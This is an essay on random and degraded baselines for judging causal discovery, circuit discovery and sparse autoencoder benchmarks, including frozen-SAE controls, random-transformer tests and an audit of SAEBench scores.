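Causal discovery papers often report precision and recall for the connections in a graph, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A graph with d nodes has M = d(d − 1)/2 possible connections. Suppose T of them are real and someone picks G at random. Each pick has a chance of T/M of being real, so on average

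correct picks = G · T/M,  precision = T/M,  recall = G/M

Ten nodes have 45 possible connections. If 30 are real, a random guess of 30 gets 20 right on average, so precision and recall are both 0.67. Guessing all 45 raises recall to 1 and leaves precision at 0.67, for an F1 of 0.8.

Petersen points out that the number of correct connections in a random guess follows the hypergeometric distribution. This gives an exact test, based on the probability that a random guess of the same size gets at least as many connections right as the algorithm. In a study of depression and heart disease among Danish men, experts drew a graph with 30 of 231 possible connections. An algorithm also returned 30, of which 10 matched. Its precision was 0.33, but a random guess would average 3.9 matches and would reach 10 about 0.2 per cent of the time. This result is much better evidence of skill than the precision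 of 0.67 on the 10-node graph.

Scores that depend on the direction of arrows have no such simple formula, so Petersen simulates the control by drawing random graphs with about as many connections as the algorithm returned. On 10-node graphs, the PC algorithm had similar precision with 30 real connections (0.85) and with 15 (0.90), while the random graphs scored 0.66 and 0.33. A random graph did at least as well as PC in 12 per cent of runs with 30 real connections, but almost never with 15.

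Comparing algorithms with random graphs can also change their ranking. On the protein data that Reisach and colleagues used, NOTEARS needed 22 corrections, the fewest of five algorithms, and PC needed 23. But NOTEARS returned only 16 connections and PC returned 24, and sparser guesses need fewer corrections. Among random graphs of matching size, 5 per cent did as well as NOTEARS, but only 0.1 per cent did as well as PC. A graph with no connections needs 20 corrections, fewer than any of the five algorithms.

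Researchers have begun to adopt this control. Deng, Lee and Aragam (2026), in *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization*, used it to check a descendant of NOTEARS on binary and count data. For binary data from sparse scale-free graphs with 10 nodes, the graphs their method produced needed 1.7 corrections on average, compared with 15.2 for random graphs of the same size. No random graph did as well in 1,000 repetitions. This rules out guessing as the explanation, but the method could still have benefited from the scale of the variables. Deng and colleagues addressed scale separately in their Gaussian experiments by using the internally standardized generator and then standardizing the data again.

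### Random circuits

The same arithmetic applies to circuits if M is the number of connections in the network and T the number in the planted circuit. With 200 connections and a circuit of 10, a random guess of 10 gets 0.5 right on average, for a precision of 0.05. A very small compiled model might have 12 connections with 8 in the circuit, and a random guess of 8 would have an average precision of 0.67. The predictor in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* had a median precision of 0.53 when it returned as many connections as the true circuit contained. That would be about ten times chance if circuits contained 5 per cent of the connections, but roughly equal to chance if they contained half.

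However, a uniformly random set of connections is a weak baseline, because most such sets don't link the input to the output. A method could beat it just by returning connected paths. A stricter control would keep the shape of the proposed circuit and shuffle which component fills each position, perhaps only among components in the same layer.

*Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2025) similarly tests proposed causal graphs when the true graph is unknown. It shuffles the nodes of a proposed graph and checks whether the original conflicts with the data less often than the shuffled versions. Petersen notes that using this test on the output of a discovery algorithm is difficult because most algorithms have already fitted the graph to the same independencies. Holding out some of the data for the test would solve this.

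### How well random directions match planted features

Recovery scores for SAEs also have a chance level, because among thousands of random latents the best match to a given feature can be fairly close. Korznikov and colleagues use a bound on the probability that a random direction in n dimensions has a cosine similarity of at least t with a fixed one, which is at most e^(−nt²/2). Among m random directions, the expected number that come this close is therefore at most m · e^(−nt²/2). Setting this to 1 gives

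t ≈ √(2 ln m / n)

This estimate is about 0.40 for 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the size of their synthetic test, and about 0.15 for 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, the size of SynthSAEBench. Both values are slightly too high, as the average best match is nearer 0.35 and 0.13, respectively.

The same score can therefore mean different things in different spaces. On SynthSAEBench with an L0 of 20, Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE had an average best cosine of 0.32, which is poor recovery but about twice the chance level. In their own 100-dimensional data, 0.32 would have been no better than random directions. A threshold of 0.8 avoids the problem in both spaces. Even in 100 dimensions, the chance that any of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature is less than one in ten billion.

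The formula assumes that random directions are spread evenly. If activations vary mostly along a few directions, random vectors with the same covariance as the activations will match common features better, which makes them a stricter control. The random baseline for the MCC has to be simulated, because the MCC pairs features with latents one-to-one, so several features can't share a latent that matches them by chance.

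### SAEs with frozen parts

On real models there are no planted features to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues made controls out of SAEs themselves. Alongside each ordinary SAE they trained three restricted versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values. The SAE learns only when to activate each latent and how strongly.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's weights stay random, which largely fixes the inputs that activate each latent. The SAE learns activation thresholds and directions.
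- In the soft-frozen version, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

The main experiments used BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Further runs covered layer 19 of the same model and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens of web text. Most comparisons across L0 levels use one random seed, but those at an L0 of 160 use three.

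Besides explained variance, Korznikov and colleagues used three scores meant to show that latents are meaningful. In the interpretability test, a language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and a second copy of the model uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate it. The probing score measures how well a classifier detects a concept such as sentiment from the one or five latents that best separate positive from negative examples. The causal editing test replaces, for example, some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended attribute and how well it preserves the others.

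The table shows BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

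In a single run with 200 latents per SAE, the fully trained SAE had an average interpretability score of 0.90 and the soft-frozen SAE had 0.88. About 30 per cent of the frozen-encoder latents scored above 0.7.

Single-latent probing is the most striking case. Guessing scores 0.50, so the frozen decoder kept almost nine tenths of the trained SAE's advantage over chance with untrained directions. For JumpReLU, both scored about 0.70. Anyone who cites single-latent probing as proof that an SAE found the model's own directions would have to explain why untrained directions do almost as well.

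The claim by Korznikov and colleagues that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong as a general description. Their headline figures take the best baseline for each score, so the 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline did well on everything. Trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs. They also scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, the non-significant differences are weak evidence that the baselines equal trained SAEs.

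### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen SAE is also a doubtful negative control, because its directions can still move a long way towards features. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction under this constraint has practically no chance of lining up exactly with a given feature in 2,304 dimensions. However, if the starting direction u is at right angles to a feature f, the SAE may move it to 0.8u + 0.6f, which has a cosine of 0.6 with f. The best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.1. The SAE can therefore learn a good deal about features, so its success doesn't show that learned directions are unnecessary.

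Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection by also testing tighter limits. When each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, its cosine with a feature orthogonal to that start could reach at most about 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the single-latent probing score only to 0.64. The learned part of the directions evidently matters more for reconstruction than for these two scores.

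The stricter versions also learn something. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a fully trained encoder, and the random directions of the one in the table were drawn to match the covariance of real activations. Its good probing score shows that a good score doesn't require learned directions, not that the SAE as a whole learned nothing.

The editing results need a different control, an edit that changes nothing. It scores 0 for the change and 1 for preservation, so it averages 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama-3-8B failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.00 and a probing score of exactly 0.50, yet it scored 0.49 on editing. The near-tie on those layers is therefore weak evidence about SAEs of any kind. The layer 12 result is more informative because the trained and soft-frozen versions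 both scored well above 0.5.

Frozen versions of TopK also scored close to the trained version on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK recovered planted features so well only because the data was simple. That doesn't follow, because if these scores cannot distinguish learned directions from random ones, they also cannot show that TopK failed to learn the right directions on Gemma.

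The experiment seems to have no published reply yet. Korznikov and colleagues discuss one likely objection, that SAEs may represent concepts with groups of latents rather than single ones. Probing with five latents partly tests this. The trained SAEs led the best frozen version by 3 to 8 per cent, which Korznikov and colleagues consider small. On layer 12, BatchTopK's lead was larger with five latents than with one, which gives the objection some support.

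For new SAE designs, they recommend training all three baselines on the same data, using several seeds, and judging each score separately. Training one SAE took about 12 hours on a single GPU, so most groups that train SAEs can also run these controls.

### SAEs trained on random networks

A researcher can also randomize the network instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson, et al., 2025) does this with Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version replaces every weight with random noise that has the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix. Another keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomizes the rest. A third uses the network's weights from before training.

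Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on each version and sampled 100 latents per SAE. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated it. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and randomized networks overlapped across layers. For the smallest, the trained network scored higher. They also cite earlier work that found clear differences for one-layer transformers and chess-playing models.

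A random network has no learned computation, but the real text it receives is sparse, because most words are absent from most sentences. If the input is Dz, a sparse sum of feature directions, a random weight matrix W turns it into WDz, a sum of the same features with new directions. An SAE can pick these out, and many of its latents activate on a single token, which makes them easy to describe and predict. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may also make their inputs sparser, but they leave open whether this effect or the sparsity already in the text matters more.

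They found that the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens does separate the trained networks from the randomized ones. This entropy is 0 bits if the latent activates on one token and 2 bits if it activates equally on four. It rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if latents there respond to more abstract properties, but stayed low in the randomized models.

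In another control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained network but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise, so the same word had a different vector each time. Interpretability scores dropped almost to chance. If this had been the only control, the score would have passed the test, because the noise destroyed both the structure of the text and everything the network does with it. The randomized networks were a harder test because they kept that structure. The noise control also had high entropy in every layer, so high entropy alone does not indicate abstraction.

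These results cover one family of models and one text dataset. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average interpretability score is not enough to show that SAEs find learned features in trained models. They do not claim that SAEs fail to find them. Their random transformers test whether a score depends on what the network learned. The frozen-SAE experiment instead uses a trained network and an SAE that is partly random, to test whether the score depends on what the SAE learned.

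### When a tie is the metric's fault

Some metrics give high scores to random output. In anomaly detection, researchers often use a "point-adjusted" F1, which counts every reading in an anomalous stretch as found if the detector flags at least one. Suppose a series has 10,000 readings and five anomalies of 100 readings each, and a detector flags 2 per cent of readings at random. It has an 87 per cent chance of hitting each anomaly at least once. On average it gets credit for 434 of the 500 anomalous readings and raises 190 false alarms, which gives an F1 of about 0.77. Without the adjustment, its F1 would be about 0.03. *Position* (2024), a critique of research in this field, found that random predictions beat leading detectors under this metric. The adjusted score therefore cannot show whether those detectors are good.

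A method can also tie with a baseline because the data are too easy, as when a node's nearest neighbours happen to match the motif planted in the graph. Or the method may be sound but badly applied, as may have happened with exact patching in MIB.

A planted-feature benchmark could help show whether a score for SAEs is at fault. The directions of a frozen-decoder SAE trained on the benchmark would match the planted features only by chance, while a TopK SAE recovers nearly all of the features when they are equally common. If a score designed for real models rated the two SAEs about equally, the score would be at fault, because only the TopK SAE has the right directions.

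Beating a control proves less than losing to one. Each control removes only the regularities its designer thought of, and a method can beat the control by using one the designer missed. For example, Braun and colleagues' compressed-computation network beat the naive solution, its trivial baseline, with the help of a mixing term in the labels that nobody had noticed at the time.

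## Does a ranking survive a change of simulator?

Someone choosing between methods doesn't need to know that one of them will score 0.88 on a real model, only which one will do best. Researchers therefore often hope that a testbed ranks methods correctly even if its scores are unrealistic. A rough way to see when this could work is to treat a method's score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality of the method + ease of the simulator + fit between the two

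If a new simulator is only easier or harder, every score moves by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. The ranking changes only when the new simulator suits one method better than another by enough to outweigh the difference in their quality. Rankings should therefore transfer best when methods differ greatly in quality, and worst when they are nearly equal or when one of them was exploiting something in the first simulator. NOTEARS lost its lead on standardized data because much of its score had come from how well it suited the original simulated data.

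### Three methods on two simulators

Suppose three methods have the following F1 scores on two simulators.

| Method | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.40 |

B and C each lose 0.30 on the second simulator. If A had lost 0.30 too, the ranking would have survived, but A loses 0.45 and falls behind B. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

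ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. A and B each move by one place and C stays, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.5. This is weak evidence of agreement, because two random orderings of three methods reach 0.5 or more half the time. Even perfect agreement happens by chance one time in six with three methods, compared with one time in 120 with five.

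The correlation also doesn't show where the winner changes. Suppose the simulators differ only in t, the share of features in hierarchies, which is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. An experimenter can build versions in between. If the scores change linearly with t, A scores 0.90 − 0.45t and B scores 0.80 − 0.30t, so B overtakes A at t = 2/3. If differences below 0.03 could be due to the random seed, there is no clear winner between about t = 0.47 and t = 0.87. A user who believes that few real features are in hierarchies can then choose A, but for a user who has no idea of the share, these results don't settle the choice.

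Changing one simulator setting at a time shows which settings affect the ranking, but it misses settings that affect it only in combination. It also doesn't test the assumptions the experimenter built into every version. Comparing simulators written independently by different teams tests those assumptions better, but if the ranking changes, the reason is harder to identify.

### Violating one assumption at a time

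Montagna, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching*, applied the one-at-a-time approach to causal simulations. Their base generator uses non-linear functions with added Gaussian noise, which suits most of the methods they tested. Each variant then breaks an assumption:

- Hidden common causes affect each pair of variables with a probability of 0.1 or 0.2.
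- Measurement error adds between 20 and 80 per cent to each variable's variance.
- Some causal effects cancel out, which violates faithfulness.
- Each observation depends on the previous one.
- A cubic function distorts each variable after the noise has entered.
- All effects are linear and the noise is non-Gaussian.

They ran 11 methods and a random baseline on more than 60,000 datasets with 5 to 50 variables. Score-matching methods performed surprisingly well despite the violations, as measured by missing and false arrows.

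These methods estimate how the logarithm of the data's probability density changes as each variable changes. Suppose Y = f(X) + N, where f is non-linear and N is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The second derivative of the log density with respect to Y is −1/σ² everywhere because Y has no effects, while the one with respect to X varies from point to point because X influences Y. A method can use this difference to find a variable with no effects, remove it, and repeat until all the variables are in causal order.

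The formula assumes Gaussian noise added to a non-linear function, so it was not obvious that such methods would work on other data. But most of the variants modify the same base generator, and any of its side effects could carry over to them. Reisach and colleagues found that variance revealed much of the causal order in non-linear simulations too. A ranking that holds under all six violations could still depend on a regularity that none of them removes.

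*Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption* (Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which small changes to a simulator reordered the methods. In a 2021 study, Curth and colleagues kept the real patient data from a benchmark for estimating treatment effects but altered the simulated outcomes so that the treatment effect became linear. The ranking of the methods shifted considerably.

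Poinsot and colleagues tested RealCause, a popular tool that trains a generative model on real data and uses it to produce benchmark datasets. They first repeated its developers' experiment and found an error of 0.17 in the average treatment effect, whose true value was 4.02. With 20 random seeds, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77. With one seed and 100 versions of the dataset, it averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. The method that ranked best under one seed or version could be among the worst under another.

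Poinsot and colleagues conclude that the field should keep using synthetic experiments but design them better, and they propose principles for doing so. The principles address three faults in current practice: the causal models are too simple, researchers fix settings such as the graph or the amount of confounding instead of drawing them at random, and the data usually satisfy every assumption of the method under test. They therefore recommend also testing methods outside the conditions where theory guarantees a correct answer. This matters for rankings because a comparison that satisfies every method's assumptions cannot show which method fails first.

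### Equal and long-tailed frequencies

Korznikov and colleagues changed only the features' frequencies between the two versions of their simulation. In the first version, every feature is active on one input in 160. In the second, the frequencies range from about one input in 16 to about one in 300,000, and half of all features are active on fewer than one in 2,000. Both versions have about 20 active features per input.

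TopK ranked first on both simulators, although its recovery fell from 99.9 to 43 per cent with the change. BatchTopK's recovery rose from 3 features out of 3,200 to at least 7 per cent, so the change did not simply make the task harder. The order of the other three designs on the long-tailed data means little, since they were only two percentage points apart.

Unlike TopK, BatchTopK limits only the average number of active latents over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. The large difference between such similar designs fits this explanation, but the researchers did not test it separately.

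### Opposite rankings on SynthSAEBench

Korznikov and colleagues then ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery with mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), the average similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent.

| Design | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | MMCS, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | MMCS, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
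| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK won again, this time on a simulator that another team had written. Matryoshka came last, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked it first.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's ranking was stable when they changed the generator. They varied one property at a time: the strength and pattern of the correlations, feature frequency, the spread of feature strengths, and the depth of the hierarchy. Matryoshka SAEs nearly always led on MCC and F1, and matching-pursuit SAEs on reconstruction. The exception, which they can't explain, was that the oldest design, a ReLU SAE with a penalty on total activity, had the highest MCC when feature strengths varied widely.

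In that test, F1 fell for every design while MCC rose. Part of the fall in F1 may come from the scoring. The generator draws each feature's strength from a normal distribution with a mean between 4 and 5 and replaces negative values with zero. At the largest standard deviation tested, 10, about a third of the strengths become zero. The paper's definition still counts those features as present, although no method could detect them.

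These tests all start from the same base generator, and none of the reported changes separates a feature's frequency from its position in the hierarchy. The tests are good evidence that Matryoshka's lead does not depend on one exact setting, but weaker evidence that it would appear in a simulator built on other principles.

### What could explain the reversal

The two studies used the same generator but differed in almost everything else.

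| | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Designs in both studies | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka |
| Other designs | ReLU with a penalty, matching pursuit | TopK |
| Recovery score | MCC and F1 | MMCS |
| Latents | 4,096 | Not restated; 3,200 in their own simulation |
| L0 | 15 to 45 | 20 and 100 |
| Training samples | 200 million | Not restated |
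| Seeds | 5 | Single values |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, so its first place does not contradict their results. The studies disagree about where Matryoshka ranks relative to BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found to be roughly level with each other. If those two count as tied, the rank correlation between the studies at an L0 of 20 is −0.87, but a correlation across only three designs is weak evidence on its own.

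The difference in metric can reverse a ranking. For example, an SAE might have a single latent for four features at right angles to one another. If the latent copies one feature exactly, the MCC is 1, because it averages over the only matched pair, but the MMCS is 0.25, because it averages over all four features and three have no match. If the latent blends all four equally, its cosine with each is 0.5, so both scores are 0.5. When latents are scarce, a design that avoids blending could therefore rank higher on MCC but lower on MMCS.

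However, the metric cannot be the whole explanation. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, an SAE that copied 4,096 features exactly would have an MMCS of about 0.35, and one whose latents each blended four features would have about 0.5. The TopK SAE reached 0.825, so either it had more latents or Korznikov and colleagues averaged over latents instead of features. If they averaged over latents, the MMCS cannot be lower than the same SAE's MCC, so their BatchTopK SAE at an L0 of 20 would have an MCC of at most about 0.32. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit by David Chanin, reports MCCs of 0.56 to 0.79 for 35 SAEs trained with the benchmark's recommended settings, including BatchTopK SAEs. So either the number of latents or the training must also have differed.

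A larger number of latents seems plausible, since Korznikov and colleagues matched the number of latents to the number of features in their own simulation. It could also explain why Matryoshka fell behind. With 4,096 latents, every design has too few, so training rewards blending features, but with 16,384, only the inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE would still have too few, because each group has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it.

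Training could matter too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got better Matryoshka SAEs with their own loss term against inactive latents than with the standard term, especially at low L0. If Korznikov and colleagues used the standard term, that could easily explain why Matryoshka trailed BatchTopK by 0.013 at an L0 of 20. It is a less convincing explanation for the 0.114 difference at an L0 of 100, since inactive latents were mainly a problem at low L0.

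Applying both metrics to the SAEs that each team has already trained would show how much the choice of metric affects the rankings. Someone could then train all four of Korznikov and colleagues' designs with 4,096 and with 16,384 latents, using both loss terms for Matryoshka. Until then, neither ranking is a good reason to choose or reject Matryoshka SAEs for a language model.

### Testing the scores themselves

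Researchers rank SAEs on real language models with scores that need no planted answer, and those rankings may also be wrong. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced *SAEBench*, the standard collection of these scores, because most earlier work relied on indirect scores of unclear practical relevance. Chanin's audit used SynthSAEBench to check whether some of SAEBench's scores track an SAE's true quality.

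One of them, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, the classifier might learn to recognise doctors from texts in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman. Suppose it gets 70 per cent right on balanced texts, while a classifier trained on balanced texts gets 90. The test then removes the latents most associated with gender, usually ten of them. If accuracy rises to 80 per cent, half the gap has closed, and the SCR score is 0.5.

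Chanin replaced "doctor" and "man" with planted features and scored 39 SAEs. Of these, 35 were ordinary trained ones, from five designs at seven levels of L0. Three were degraded controls. Two of these had random weights, and the third had its decoder directions shuffled so that they no longer matched its encoder. The last SAE was an oracle with the exact directions and values of the first 4,096 features.

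With ten latents removed, SCR ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The table gives each score's rank correlation with MCC across the trained SAEs. It includes targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which measures whether removing latents damages the classifier for one class more than the classifiers for similar classes. Chanin tested TPP on common features, which an SAE of this size should learn, and, as a negative control, on rare features, which it should not.

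| Score | 10 latents removed | 100 removed | 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

When 500 latents were removed, better SAEs tended to have worse SCR scores, probably because a good SAE represents the unwanted feature with only one or a few latents, so removing 500 mostly destroys information the classifier needs. TPP tracked SAE quality better on the features meant as a negative control, so it seems to measure something other than what its designers intended.

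Probing with a few latents did better. When the concepts were logical combinations of common features and the classifier could use 16 latents, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the MCC. For single common features, though, accuracy was above 0.99 for nearly every trained SAE, so the test could hardly distinguish an SAE with an MCC of 0.56 from one with an MCC of 0.79.

Chanin also repeated the audit on three variants of the generator. Among trained SAEs, the correlation between SCR (with ten latents removed) and the MCC was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more, 0.30 when features were half as frequent, and −0.10 when they were 1.5 times as frequent. He concludes that noise from the choice of test tasks cannot explain this range.

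The data don't fully support that conclusion, because each variant had only five trained SAEs and one seed. By a rough calculation, two samples of five SAEs would show correlations this far apart about one time in eight even if the underlying correlation were the same, and more often if they were picked as the highest and lowest of several results. The oracle's poor rank and the negative correlation at 500 latents are stronger evidence against SCR, because they come from all 35 SAEs and three sets of tasks.

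### Judging real-model scores by a synthetic standard

The audit is partly circular because it tests whether SCR works on language models by using a simulator whose resemblance to them is in doubt. If features in real models are arranged differently, SCR could perform better or worse on those models than it did in the audit. Chanin also helped develop both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench.

Chanin acknowledges that even a score that passes his tests may not be correct on language models, and that extending the results to other simulators is open work. But the evidence against SCR and TPP comes from a language model as well as from planted features. He also trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training. Reconstruction and most other scores improved, but SCR and TPP with 500 latents removed got worse. With ten removed, SCR declined for both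 BatchTopK SAEs.

This second argument assumes that training improves the features. That is usually reasonable, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that training can make the features worse when L0 is too low. In that case, a falling score could reflect a real decline, although it would be odd for so many other scores to rise at the same time.

The degraded controls can also be run on real models, where different scores do well. Shuffling the decoder of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B lowered its SCR score from 0.21 to about zero, as it should. Its accuracy in a probing test with five latents hardly changed (0.858 before and 0.857 after), because probing uses only the encoder. Yet on synthetic data, probing accuracy tracked the MCC better than any other score did, even though the MCC depends only on the decoder. The two can agree across ordinary SAEs because training usually improves the encoder and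 decoder together. A new design that improved one at the expense of the other could break that agreement, so probing might rank it wrongly even if the simulator were perfectly realistic.

Repeated training runs also show how much SAEs must differ for a ranking of them to be meaningful. The rankings from different SAEBench scores had an average correlation of 0.44 for the four SAEs in the long training runs, which differed in design and L0, but only 0.08 for four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one training setting. With ten latents removed, a different one of those four Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on SCR for each of three training seeds. Many papers on SAEs report improvements about as large as the differences among those four, and a ranking that changes with the seed is unlikely to survive a change of simulator.
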